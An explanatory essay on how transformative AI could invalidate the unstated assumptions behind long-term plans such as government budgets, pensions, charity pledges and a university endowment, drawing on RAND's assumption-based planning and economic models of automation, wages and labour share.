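# How transformative AI could break the assumptions behind long-term plans

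## What long-term plans take for granted and how AI could change it

Long-term plans commit money and effort now for results that arrive decades later. Governments project their budgets thirty years ahead, pension schemes take contributions from people in their twenties, and charities run campaigns that succeed long after the staff have left. Planners rarely write down the conditions these plans depend on, because the conditions have held for generations. Economies grow by a few percent a year, most adults earn their living from work, and the organisations that make promises usually still exist when the promises fall due. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make some of these conditions false while the plans are still running.

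### Three plans and what they leave unsaid

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget estimates for the United States Congress, projects federal spending, taxes and debt thirty years ahead. CBO (2026) states that its figures hold if tax and spending laws generally stay as they are. CBO's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) projects growth of 1.8 percent a year from 2027 to 2036. It also projects that wages and salaries will stay at about 42 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, throughout that period. These figures also rest on less visible assumptions, including that total wages grow when output grows and that "employed" and "unemployed" remain useful categories for adults.

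A 30-year-old who joins a pension scheme in 2026 will pay in until about 2063 and may draw a pension into the 2080s. The scheme's actuary will state assumptions about investment returns, wage growth and life expectancy. The actuary is unlikely to state the assumptions that she will earn a wage for most of the years until 2063 and that she will stop working at a predictable age.

A charity with a tiny budget can plan almost as far ahead. Suppose one spends the next two years persuading supermarket chains to pledge to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2041. Nearly all the benefit comes after the deadline. For the money to do any good, the chains must still exist in 2041, under owners who feel bound by the pledge. Shoppers must still buy eggs, farms must still keep hens, and somebody must notice if a chain breaks its pledge.

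Each of these conditions is a *background assumption*, something a plan needs to be true but does not state or defend. Planners are not at fault for making them, since nobody could list everything that has to go right by 2041, and most of it will go right.

### What counts as transformative AI

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. The comparison comes from a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared his definition with three others and found all four somewhat ambiguous. They still preferred the term to "human-level AI" because a system could transform society without thinking like a person.

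Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also distinguish three things people mean by "transformative". A technology can permanently change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. It can spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. Or it can change how civilisation works, for which their only examples are the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The definition above requires this third kind of change, so AI that proved as useful as electricity would not meet it.

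As of December 2026, AI systems work as agents that can pursue a goal for hours, writing and running programs and checking the results without a person directing each step. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have proved famous, decades-old mathematical conjectures, and they write most of the code at the leading companies that develop them. Researchers outside those companies use them too. Wossnig (2026) reports in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* that two commercial models were used to help write and debug a simulation of the economy, produce the figures and draft the paper. Methods for monitoring such systems and making them do what their developers intend remain imperfect.

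Anyone who commits money now does so while serious people still disagree about whether abilities like these will remake society, and how fast. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned that AI could remove a large share of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment into double digits within a few years. Wossnig, who recounts the warning, calls the evidence mixed on whether national figures show such losses yet. Economists at the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expect a much smaller effect. According to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, they add 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth for AI, which compounds to about 1 percent of output after ten years. Technologies this broad have often raised productivity only after a long series of complementary inventions, which gives the cautious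 view some support. But CBO based its forecast on economic developments up to early December 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

### Three ways an assumption can fail

In the mildest failure, a number in the plan turns out to be wrong. If a planner assumes growth of 2 percent a year and the economy grows by 4 percent, after thirty years it will be 3.2 times its starting size instead of the planned 1.8. The error is large, but every line of the plan still means the same thing, and the planner can put in the new figure and recalculate. Much of the public argument about the American budget is likewise over the value of one variable, the growth rate. Ma (2026) reports in *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible'...* that CBO expects growth of 1.8 percent and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expects about 3 percent, while CBO's director says that stabilizing the debt through growth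 alone would take 5 to 6 percent.

It is worse when a relationship breaks, for example when output grows but wages do not. American payroll taxes are charged on wages, bring in 5.7 percent of GDP and pay for most of the state pension. If the economy grows by 4 percent a year for ten years instead of the 1.8 percent CBO projects, it ends up 24 percent larger than projected. If wages keep their share of output, payroll tax revenue is also 24 percent higher than projected. But if total wages stay flat after inflation because AI does the additional work, they fall from 42 to 28 percent of GDP, and at unchanged tax rates payroll taxes bring in 16 percent less than projected.

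The assumption that wages stay flat simplifies the arithmetic. Wossnig explains the reasoning behind recent proposals to tax AI. In rich countries, tax takes about a third of what it costs to employ someone. When software does the same job, the value of that work becomes profit or capital gains, which governments tax far more lightly.

Sometimes a category stops applying, so the planner has no correct figure to enter. The unemployment rate counts people who have no job and are looking for one. If most adults lived on dividends or state payments and stopped looking, the rate could be the 4.2 percent that CBO projects for the early 2030s while hardly anyone worked. "Retirement" would also stop applying to many people, because they would never have had a working life to retire from.

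The egg campaign is vulnerable to this too. By 2037, a chain that signed the pledge might have sold its name to one buyer and its warehouses to another, while an automated purchasing service owned by neither buyer decides what reaches people's kitchens. It would then be impossible to say whether the company was keeping its pledge, because the company would no longer exist. Wossnig makes a related distinction between AI that works inside a firm and AI that replaces it, and calls the second the most important thing still missing from the simulation.

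A single event can change a number in a plan, break a relationship the plan assumes, and make one of its categories obsolete. These failures should be kept separate because they need different repairs. If a number changes, the planner needs a new figure, and if a relationship breaks, a new equation. If a category no longer applies, the planner has to decide again what the plan is for.

### What sensitivity analysis can catch

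Careful planners already test their figures with sensitivity analysis, changing one input and holding the rest fixed to see how far the result shifts. In CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy and the Budget*, for example, federal debt in 2053 reaches 181 percent of GDP in the central projection, 137 percent if productivity grows half a percentage point faster than expected, and 228 percent if it grows half a point slower. CBO repeated the analysis in the May 2025 edition. According to the Senate Budget Committee's *CBO Issues Scary As Hell New Debt Projections* (2026), CBO ran another in September 2026 for interest rates a percentage point above its projection, which is about where rates already stood.

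The limits of the method are easiest to see in symbols. Write the forecast as

*y = f(x, θ)*

where *x* stands for inputs such as growth and interest rates, *θ* for the coefficients that link them to the result (how much of each extra dollar of output goes to wages, for instance), and *f* for the equations themselves. Sensitivity analysis changes *x* and recomputes *y*. If the only thing wrong is a number in *x*, this gives the right answer. If the real *θ* has changed, the calculation still uses the old one, and the answer can have the wrong sign: in the payroll example, a planner who merely raised growth to 4 percent would expect a windfall and get a shortfall. And if a category has stopped applying, part of *x* no longer measures anything.

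More elaborate versions have the same weakness. Wossnig runs a global sensitivity analysis, which varies many inputs together and estimates how much each contributes to the spread in the results, but does not change the equations. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings Institution working paper, adds effects specific to AI to a budget model, including lower mortality, changes in who works and higher defence spending. Growth still has by far the largest effect on deficits over the ten years the paper covers. That is a good reason to watch growth closely, but the comparison includes only the effects that were built into the model.

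In its 2023 scenarios, CBO gives no specific results once debt passes 250 percent of GDP, because it is too unsure how debt that high would affect the economy. It also does not call that level a tipping point, because it cannot confidently predict whether or when an abrupt change would come.

A planner can learn more by expressing a suspect relationship as a number and varying it, though this helps only if someone has thought to question the relationship. Wossnig does this with the creation of new kinds of work, and labour's share of income ends up between about 40 and 60 percent, depending on how much new work appears.

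### Structural breaks and the Lucas critique

A *structural break* is a change in the relationships between quantities that makes a model fitted to earlier data misleading. Economists ran into this problem in the 1970s, when many governments forecast with systems of hundreds of equations whose coefficients economists had estimated from past correlations. One well-known correlation was the Phillips curve. Unemployment had tended to be lower in years when inflation was higher, so it seemed that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation.

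In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas explained why a government could not count on higher inflation to create jobs. The correlation between inflation and employment came from choices that workers and firms had made while they expected little inflation. Once a government raises inflation on purpose, people come to expect it, wages and prices go up to match, and the extra jobs disappear. More generally, relationships estimated under one regime may not hold under another, which economists call the Lucas critique.

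Lucas's followers tried to make their models hold up under new policies by basing them on what they thought underlay behaviour, mainly people's preferences and the available technology. They reasoned that a new tax or interest-rate policy would not change these. This approach helps less with AI, because AI changes the available technology.

Wossnig makes the same point about the 2026 simulation, which follows 2,000 households through decades of automation to see which taxes would still raise money. Its households follow fixed rules, so the usual Lucas critique applies. A deeper limitation, according to the paper, is that the simulation studies a change in what firms are, how they produce value and what labour does, but relies on "parameters calibrated to the world before that change".

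One of those parameters is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input, such as machines, can replace another, such as workers. Wossnig sets it at 0.6 within each type of work, based on research on past economies. At that value, machines still need people alongside them. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the results for public finances depend mainly on this elasticity, and Wossnig grants that it may not be stable. That is why the advice is to trust the paper's rankings of taxes and discount its magnitudes. This advice seems right, but even the rankings depend on "firm" and "foreign owner" keeping their current meanings.

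CBO's forecasts rely on the past more openly. Betz (2025) explains in *CBO's Economic Forecast* that the agency bases its long-run figure for productivity growth on a weighted average of the previous 25 years, to which staff add the effects of any large departure from that record. This method is sensible in ordinary times. But if productivity growth changed sharply in 2028, much of the average would still reflect growth before the change for years afterwards, and the forecast's accuracy would depend on how well staff adjusted for it.

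### Malthus and the end of an old pattern

Thomas Malthus's theory of population is the classic case of a good model that stopped holding when conditions changed. Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, published *An Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798. He argued that population, left unchecked, doubles every 25 years, while food supply grows by at most a fixed amount over each such period. In his model, when wages rise, more children are born and survive. They grow up to compete for the same work and food, and wages fall back towards the level that just keeps a family alive.

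Malthus's theory described the centuries before him well. The Black Death of 1348–49 killed a third or more of England's people, and over the following century real wages rose. Population recovered in the sixteenth century and wages fell again.

Then the pattern stopped. England and Wales had about 9 million people at the first census in 1801, 18 million in 1851 and 32.5 million in 1901. On Malthus's account, this growth should have pushed wages down to subsistence, but by 1901 an ordinary wage bought far more than in his day. Birth rates had also been falling since the 1870s while incomes rose, the reverse of what he described. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who calls the industrial revolution a phase transition in which "the old parameters no longer hold".

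Another three centuries of wage records would only have made Malthus more confident in his theory. Steam engines were already running in English mines and mills when he wrote, but he could not have predicted their effect on wages from past wages alone. Wages rose slowly at first, and historians still argue about when the gains began. Someone who checked the theory against the facts in 1815 could easily have thought it sound. Parliament cut back relief for the poor in 1834, partly on Malthusian grounds, when the relationship Malthus had described between population and wages was already breaking down.

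His case is also rare. Electricity, the car and the computer all changed daily life without a break on that scale, and a forecaster who predicted a new industrial revolution from each would have been wrong all three times.

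## How to find the assumptions a plan depends on

A planner needs to find the few assumptions that a plan depends on and that could fail while the plan is still running. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed a method for this called *assumption-based planning*. James Dewar, a RAND mathematician, and his colleague Morlie Levin began work on it in 1987, when the US Army was deciding how to fight thirty years later. The Army had been extrapolating trends. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) argues that in very uncertain times this produces a believable future that probably won't happen. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, the Army's short-range plans became almost as uncertain as its long-range ones.

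### The five steps

Dewar's book *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) explains the method with a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The host first lists the plan's assumptions, which are that the guest is free on Friday, a table is available, the evening is dry, and the car starts. The host then picks out the assumptions that are both *load-bearing* (the plan would have to change significantly if they failed) and *vulnerable* (a plausible event could make them fail in time to matter). The assumption that the guest is free is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable if the dinner is a first date and fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday.

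The third step is to choose signposts, which are signs that an assumption is failing, such as a forecast of rain. The fourth is to take shaping actions, which make an assumption more likely to hold, such as having the car repaired. The fifth is to take hedging actions in case it fails anyway, such as asking a neighbour now whether their car is free on Friday. These three steps depend only on the first two, so planners can take them in any order.

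*Assumption-Based Planning* warns that the method is no use for planning from scratch. It needs an existing plan, and that plan must contain some hard choices, because planners show what they believe about the future when they give something up. RAND once tried the method on a list of equipment the Army would buy if money were no object. The list covered almost anything that might happen, so the researchers found only very general assumptions in it.

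### Step one: listing the assumptions

Dewar and colleagues divide unstated assumptions into those that nobody has noticed and those that people know about but prefer not to mention. For example, one Army document was based on the unstated assumption that the country would still have a separate army in fifteen years. Dewar and colleagues expect the worst surprises from judgements that an organisation has come to treat as facts.

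One way to find unstated assumptions, suggested by Dewar, is to ask why anyone expects each action to work. Dewar advises starting with statements that record a real choice, such as "We will stress offensive operations", since an army could sensibly do the opposite. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is a poor place to start because no army would aim for bad soldiers. In the campaign against caged hens, the charity might publish a list of supermarket chains that break their pledge because it expects customers to go elsewhere. That assumes people still choose where their food comes from.

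Dewar also suggests testing each statement by writing down its opposite and asking what in the plan would have to change. This separates what an organisation cares about from what its plan depends on. The Army assumed that it would fight alongside other nations, and it had spent a great deal preparing to do so. But its plans would stay the same if it sometimes fought alone, so the assumption was not load-bearing. It also assumed that its long-range weapons would work against future enemies. That assumption was load-bearing, because the whole concept would be at risk if the weapons didn't work.

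Dewar, too, advises bringing in outsiders, and suggests showing a newcomer the list with a note that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of. People enjoy adding something obvious to such a list, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical hidden assumptions turn up this way. IrregularChat Wiki's *Key Assumptions Check* describes a similar exercise used by intelligence analysts, which also includes outsiders from the start.

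The psychologist Gary Klein popularised a different method, the "premortem", in 2007. Everyone involved imagines that the plan has already failed and writes down why. Dewar's fifth step is similar, but there planners take an assumption already on their list and imagine a world in which it has broken. Because a premortem starts from the plan's failure, it can expose an assumption that nobody had listed.

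### What RAND found in the Army's plans

In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for its operations in the early twenty-first century, against changes over the following 15 to 20 years. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed describe in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI* how they analyzed the concept's main document. It contained the word "will" more than 470 times and "must" 93 times, but "therefore" only five times. They used these words to separate statements about the world from statements about what the Army would do, then tried to supply the missing "therefores" linking the two.

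An action without a stated reason pointed to an unstated assumption. For instance, the document called for better ways to stop soldiers from firing on their own side, without explaining why. The researchers inferred two assumptions: that friend and foe would be harder to tell apart on a thinly occupied battlefield, and that the public would tolerate fewer such deaths. A statement about the world without an action usually meant that the Army had not yet made a decision.

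The researchers listed 51 stated assumptions and 21 unstated ones. The Army sent all 72 to 36 of its planning units, and 30 replied. They disagreed widely about which assumptions mattered, but thirteen stood out as both important and vulnerable. The greatest weakness concerned "operations other than war", such as peacekeeping. According to the document, these would need a lot of people, but the concept as a whole relied on technology to replace people, and nobody had decided how to resolve the conflict. The planners also rejected several unstated assumptions that the concept's developers had admitted to holding, including that the Army can always force an enemy to fight. One stated assumption, that Asia would need the most attention, came from one person's comment on a draft, and most of those who reviewed it disagreed.

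The Army already knew it had difficulty with peacekeeping, and the concept's developers knew about the undecided questions that drew the most comment. The study was more useful for identifying the concept's unstated assumptions, which other Army planners thought were wrong.

### Step two: finding what could break

Any assumption can fail given enough time, so planners have to set an end date before they can call one vulnerable. RAND then asks them to list events that would be a change from today, could plausibly happen by that date and would matter to the organisation. Dewar and colleagues warn that analysts tend to predict what *will* happen instead of considering what *could*. Technical experts often underestimate how quickly change can come. Others see a change but don't recognise that it could affect them, like the Swiss watchmakers who produced the first digital watch and dismissed it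 as a curiosity.

Most assumptions can fail in several ways. For decades the U.S. Army assumed that it would keep a large force in Europe. That assumption could have failed because an enemy overran Europe, the host countries asked the Americans to leave, or American voters demanded a withdrawal. It actually failed because the threat disappeared, which few planners would have named as the most likely cause. When listing the ways an assumption could fail, it helps to include some of the odder possibilities.

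To keep sixteen experts from extrapolating the news, the RAND team asked them to imagine that they had been asleep for thirty years and had to work out what the Army was now for. They could first ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world. Their questions, such as whether the United Nations could now enforce its decisions or whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons, showed which changes they thought mattered. The team compared the questions with 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept and chose four for closer study. All the experts worked at RAND and almost half were serving officers, so the range of views was narrow. According to the 1993 report, it is almost better to use people from outside the organisation for this step, whereas the first step needs people who know it well.

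### Four questions to ask about AI

RAND's experts asked mainly about politics and weapons. A planner concerned about AI can ask four more questions about each step of a plan.

A planner can check whether each step in a plan works only because human labour is scarce. Wages and payroll taxes depend on that scarcity, and so do many safeguards. For example, a town council can read every objection to a new road because each one takes an evening to write. If residents' AI agents each file fifty objections, the consultation stops working even though the law has not changed.

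If a plan needs a court, regulator or board to react to a change in time, the planner should write down how quickly the change could arrive and how long the institution would take to respond. A board that meets four times a year can manage a problem that develops over a decade, but may not manage one that develops between meetings.

A plan may assume that today's organisations will still exist when it comes due. To check, it helps to list every organisation that has a duty to perform more than ten years from now, along with who would take over that duty if the organisation closed.

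A plan may depend on public values moving in a known direction. The egg campaign's pledge, for example, will be easier to enforce if concern for animals keeps growing. The planner should ask what would happen to the pledge if that concern stopped growing or reversed.

For most steps in most plans, the answer to all four questions will be no. If any answer is yes, the assumption goes on the list for the second step of this method, though it may still hold.

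### A worked example: an endowment with a 40-year rule

Suppose a university has an endowment of $1 billion in 2026 and its trustees adopt a spending rule that runs until 2066. Each year they will spend 4.5 percent of the fund's value at the start of the year, half on scholarships for students from poor families and half on professors' salaries. They expect the investments to earn 4.5 percent a year after inflation, so the fund should keep its purchasing power, and gifts from graduates should make it grow.

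The rule mentions only returns, inflation and gifts. The table adds assumptions that the trustees might find by asking why each part of the plan should work. An assumption has "high" load if the trustees would have to rewrite the rule or rethink its purpose should it fail, and "medium" load if they could adjust the amounts instead. Vulnerability is a judgement about the whole period to 2066. Another group could reasonably dispute several of these ratings.

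| Assumption | Load | Vulnerability | Event that would break it | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Investments earn 4.5 percent a year after inflation | High | High | AI pushes returns far above their past average, or AI shares crash and stay low | Number |
| 2. A broad portfolio of shares captures its part of economic growth | High | Medium | Most AI profits go to companies or states in which the fund cannot invest | Relationship |
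| 3. Graduates keep giving at about the present rate | Medium | High | Graduates' salaries fall | Number |
| 4. A degree leads to better-paid work | High | High | AI does most entry-level graduate work | Relationship |
| 5. A professor's salary buys research and teaching that would cost more elsewhere | High | High | AI does both for less | Relationship |
| 6. A "student" is someone who enrols for several years to prepare for a career | High | Medium | Most people no longer have careers to prepare for | Category |
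| 7. The university still exists and can receive the money | High | Low | The university closes or splits into separate businesses | Category |
| 8. Governments tax the fund's income lightly | Medium | High | Wage taxes shrink and legislators look for other revenue | Number |
| 9. Trustees and courts can change the fund's purposes in time | High | Medium | Conditions change faster than a court can approve new terms | Relationship |
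| 10. Carrying out the donors' wishes does what the public thinks good | Medium | Medium | The public comes to prefer other ways of helping poor families | Relationship |

The trustees have probably tested the first assumption already. If returns average 3 percent instead of 4.5, and no gifts arrive, the fund's purchasing power falls to 55 percent of its starting value by 2066. That is a serious loss, but the trustees would know how to respond. A test of returns would miss the fourth and fifth assumptions, which rate high on both counts. If they failed, the fund could meet every financial target while paying for scholarships that no longer helped the students who received them.

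There are good reasons to expect many of the assumptions in the table to hold. Several European universities have survived for more than 700 years, through plague, revolution and the arrival of printing, which is why the seventh assumption rates low. American graduates' earnings advantage grew while computers spread through offices in the 1980s and 1990s. The tax assumption looks weaker, with or without AI, because Congress raised the top tax rate on the richest private universities' investment income from 1.4 to 8 percent in 2025.

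### Failures that share a cause

Working through the table one row at a time would be a mistake, because one event can damage several assumptions. Suppose AI does most entry-level graduate work by 2035. A degree no longer leads to better-paid work, so fewer people want one. Graduates earn less and donate less. Governments that relied on taxing wages look for money elsewhere, and endowments are an easy target. The trustees ask a court to approve new purposes for the fund and find that hundreds of other charities have asked too. The change in graduate work has then damaged the third, fourth, eighth and ninth assumptions, and probably the sixth.

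Planners who treat linked assumptions as independent can badly underestimate the chance that they all fail together. Suppose a plan has five assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of failing by 2066. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, and the chance that at least one fails is 67 percent. If the assumptions fail only when a single event breaks all five, and that event has a 20 percent chance of happening, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 5 and the chance of losing none is 80 percent. On average, one assumption fails in either case, but trustees who wrongly assume independence will prepare for scattered, small problems instead of the loss of all five at once.

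RAND's guidance is weak on assumptions that could fail from a shared cause. Dewar and colleagues observe that *M* vulnerable assumptions can fail in 2^*M* − 1 combinations, which is 1,023 for the ten in the table. They therefore tell planners to treat each failure separately unless a particular combination clearly deserves attention. Yet they also give a good example of a shared cause. Signs in 1985 that the Soviet Union was about to break up would have undermined assumptions about nuclear deterrence, military bases, containment and the future of NATO.

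Planners can avoid checking the thousand combinations by choosing three or four large events and marking every assumption in the table that each would break. This also shows which failures offset one another. An event that ruins the market for graduates might also raise share prices, leaving the trustees with more money and less to spend it on. A crash in AI shares would cut returns and perhaps gifts, while students and professors carried on much as before. The trustees would need a different response to each event, which they could not see by rating the ten assumptions separately.

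### How the exercise goes wrong

The most common practical problem is that the list of assumptions gets too long. The 1993 report sets no limit, though it calls 2,000 assumptions "clearly too many". It advises planners to include too many at first, then shorten the list by keeping only those whose failure would require a bigger change in the plan. It also recommends that the organisation's leaders agree to each cut, because a planner who drops an assumption without asking them has decided for them that it is safe.

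Some assumptions are too vague to be false. The Force XXI list begins with "Change will be constant", and no event in the next twenty years could have contradicted that. "AI will affect higher education" is also too vague. Planners could check a more specific claim, such as "In 2040 graduates under 30 will earn at least 20 percent more than non-graduates of the same age". In *The Joker Is Wild*, an article on military planning, the retired American general Marshall (2011) advises planners to look again at the wording of any assumption that seems almost certain or almost impossible.

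Planners can also rate assumptions according to what they hope is true. Marshall's example is Germany's Schlieffen Plan of the First World War, which depended on Britain staying out and France falling in six weeks. Both assumptions were wrong. University trustees are likewise poor judges of whether people will still want universities. People who did not write the plan should rate the assumptions too, and the trustees should see both the average rating and how far the ratings differ. Marshall's rating scales include a separate mark for "uncertain", which helps because a rater with no idea might otherwise choose the comfortable answer.

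### Evidence that the method improves plans

The evidence is thin and comes mostly from the people who developed the method. Dewar admits that it is hard to measure directly how many surprises the method has prevented, and offers cases instead. In late 2000 the RAND team told a manufacturer that its plans appeared to assume a permanent boom. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so. Dewar claims only that the company was not entirely surprised, though it was unprepared. In the other case, the Army changed its doctrine after RAND pointed out that the old one relied on America keeping its lead in long-range weapons. America kept its lead, and nobody can tell whether the new doctrine made any difference.

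A fair test would give the same problem to two groups of planners, only one of which used the method, and compare the results years later. RAND's 1993 report accepts that following a single plan proves nothing without a rival plan for comparison. It instead judges the method by whether planners find it useful, and calls it a success on that basis. Wide use is some evidence for the method, and Dewar lists all four US armed services, at least two foreign militaries, universities and businesses among its users. But in 2011 Marshall complained that American joint military doctrine still required planners to use valid assumptions without giving them any method for checking validity.

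Exercises of this kind can even do harm. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* re-examines a failed attempt at scenario planning, a related technique in which managers work through several imagined futures. It argues that the exercise can trigger the habits managers use to protect themselves from stress, and so reinforce the inertia it was meant to cure. The best argument for using assumption-based planning anyway is that it takes little time relative to the stakes. The endowment's trustees, who are deciding how to spend $45 million a year, could complete the first two steps in a few meetings.

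## Checking assumptions about growth, jobs and wages

Long-term plans in rich countries usually assume that output per person will grow by about 2 percent a year, that wages will rise with productivity, and that labour's share of national income will stay roughly stable. The growth assumption has the longest record behind it. The Stanford economist Jones (2026) writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that American growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years.

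The average hourly wage equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of output, so assuming that wages grow as fast as productivity is the same as assuming that the labour share stays constant. In the United States, that share fell from 67.8 percent in 1987 to 58.4 percent in 2019, according to official figures cited in *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026). A planner who forecast productivity perfectly in 1987 but assumed a constant share would have overestimated the average wage in 2019 by 16 percent.

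### Why these patterns have lasted

Firms can build machines as fast as savings allow, but the number of workers grows slowly. As long as machines need people to work alongside them, each new machine makes workers relatively scarcer, and employers bid up wages.

Growth has depended on a limited supply of researchers too. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, uses a standard model in which the growth rate of technology *Z* is

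*g = R / Z^β*

where *R* is research effort and *β* measures how much harder new ideas become to find as knowledge advances. Because *Z* keeps rising, a fixed number of researchers would produce slower and slower growth. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, technology settles at a growth rate of *n/β*. With *n* at 1 percent and *β* at 2, that is half a percent a year. A slowly growing research workforce keeps technology advancing but cannot make it accelerate.

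Automation has also been part of ordinary growth for a long time. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, estimate that 87 percent of US productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving. The estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's judgment of how many tasks businesses automated each year. When Jones and Tonetti halve ChatGPT's answer, the gap between how fast machines and people improve at their tasks drops from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. But if the estimate is even roughly right, 2 percent growth already includes a lot of automation, and more automation need not mean faster growth.

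### How easily machines replace people

Economists often describe production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, *σ*. With equal weights on machines *M* and labour *L*, output is

*Y = (½M^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)*, where *ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*.

With one unit each of machine input and labour, output is 1 and labour receives half of it. If machine input then increases a hundredfold and labour stays the same, the effect depends on *σ*. When *σ* is 2, *ρ* is ½, so output rises to (5 + ½)², or about 30, and labour's share falls to ½ divided by 5½, or 9 percent. When *σ* is 0.5, *ρ* is −1, so output rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or just under 2, and labour's share rises to 99 percent.

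| *σ* | Output | Labour share | Wage, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99% | 3.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 30 | 9% | 5.5 |
| Infinite | 50.5 | 1% | 1 |

The last column shows why the labour share is a poor guide to wages. Workers earn more at *σ* = 2, where they receive 9 percent of output, than at *σ* = 0.5, where they receive nearly all of it. The wage stays where it was only when machines and people are completely interchangeable. It never falls in this example, because the formula adds machines without changing which jobs they can do. But wages can fall when machines take over work that people used to do for pay.

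Much of the dispute about AI and growth is about which row of the table applies, and to which tasks. Suppose nine junior lawyers at a firm draft contracts and one partner reviews them, and together they finish one contract an hour. Then AI becomes able to draft. If the juniors can all review, the firm finishes ten contracts an hour. If only the partner can, it still finishes one, and the juniors' drafting skill is worth no more than the cost of running the software. AI completely replaces people within drafting, but drafts are no use without reviews, so *σ* is low across tasks.

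In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are interchangeable within any task that machines can do, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3. They base that number on studies of capital and labour, which mostly find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Autor and Kausik's estimates are higher, at 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers, whose owners received about 4.3 percent of American business income around 2000 and receive about 3 percent now. Computing power became so cheap that its share of income fell even as its use grew enormously, as happens when the elasticity is below 1. All this evidence comes from machines that could not do most of what people do, so it is better evidence about the elasticity between tasks than about how many tasks will stay human.

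### A smaller share of a larger total

Autor and Kausik argue that in practice a falling labour share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. When firms automate, output grows but workers get a smaller fraction of it, and the average wage rises if the growth more than offsets the smaller fraction. They prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that maximizes wages depends only on capital per worker, and they estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve countries they studied. For the United States, they find that a 1 percent fall in the share raises the average wage by 2.4 percent, and that the falling share produced about 16 percent of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

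These estimates deserve little weight because they depend on the units in which capital is counted, and a real effect would not. In the simplest version of the formula, where *σ* is 1, a 1 percent fall in the labour share *λ* changes the wage by *λ* ln(*k*) − 1 percent, where *k* is capital per hour of work. If *λ* is 0.6 and *k* is 200 dollars, the wage rises by 2.2 percent. If the same capital is counted as 0.2 thousand dollars, the wage falls by 2 percent.

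The broader point still holds, since the table above shows wages rising while the labour share falls. But Autor and Kausik acknowledge its limits. Average wages can rise while pay falls in some sectors, and if the labour share shrinks because firms have gained market power, wages fall directly. Once the share is below the wage-maximizing level, further falls in it also reduce wages, so the argument gives no reason to expect wages to rise if the share is heading towards zero.

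### If AI can do all the essential work

Restrepo thinks that is where the share is heading. His model assumes that AI can eventually do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He divides work into "bottleneck" tasks, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, and "supplementary" tasks, which it doesn't. Bottleneck tasks may include energy and logistics, while live performance and hospitality may be supplementary. A growing economy needs ever more of each bottleneck task, and the number of people is limited, so computers end up doing some of every such task. Some supplementary work may still be done only by people.

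Wages then depend on the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. If the computing needed to do an accountant's job costs $60,000 a year, no employer will pay an accountant much more than that. The accountant still has a job, because computing power is scarce and has other uses. But wages do not keep growing with computing power as output does, so labour's share of income tends to zero.

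Total wages need not fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues that a representative group of workers could always withdraw into a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, so in a competitive market they would not accept less in total for staying. The argument fails if the group also needs land or energy, because it would have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That would be little help to a worker who owns no land. The argument also applies only to total wages, so an accountant, for example, could still lose a great deal.

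Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how soon labour's share of income could fall. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so the world's computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Capacity has grown about a thousandfold since 2007. At that pace it would match eight billion brains in thirty to forty years, and by his formula labour could then receive at most half of income. This could happen much sooner if AI needs less computing than a brain does, or if firms build data centres faster. Still, these figures suggest that a labour share near zero matters more to a pension running into the 2080s than to a campaign ending in 2041.

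How wages change during the transition matters, as well as where they end up. If computing power is the limit, Restrepo finds that firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout, though some workers' wages fall temporarily. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough can spread immediately, and workers take a sudden pay cut when AI automates their last task.

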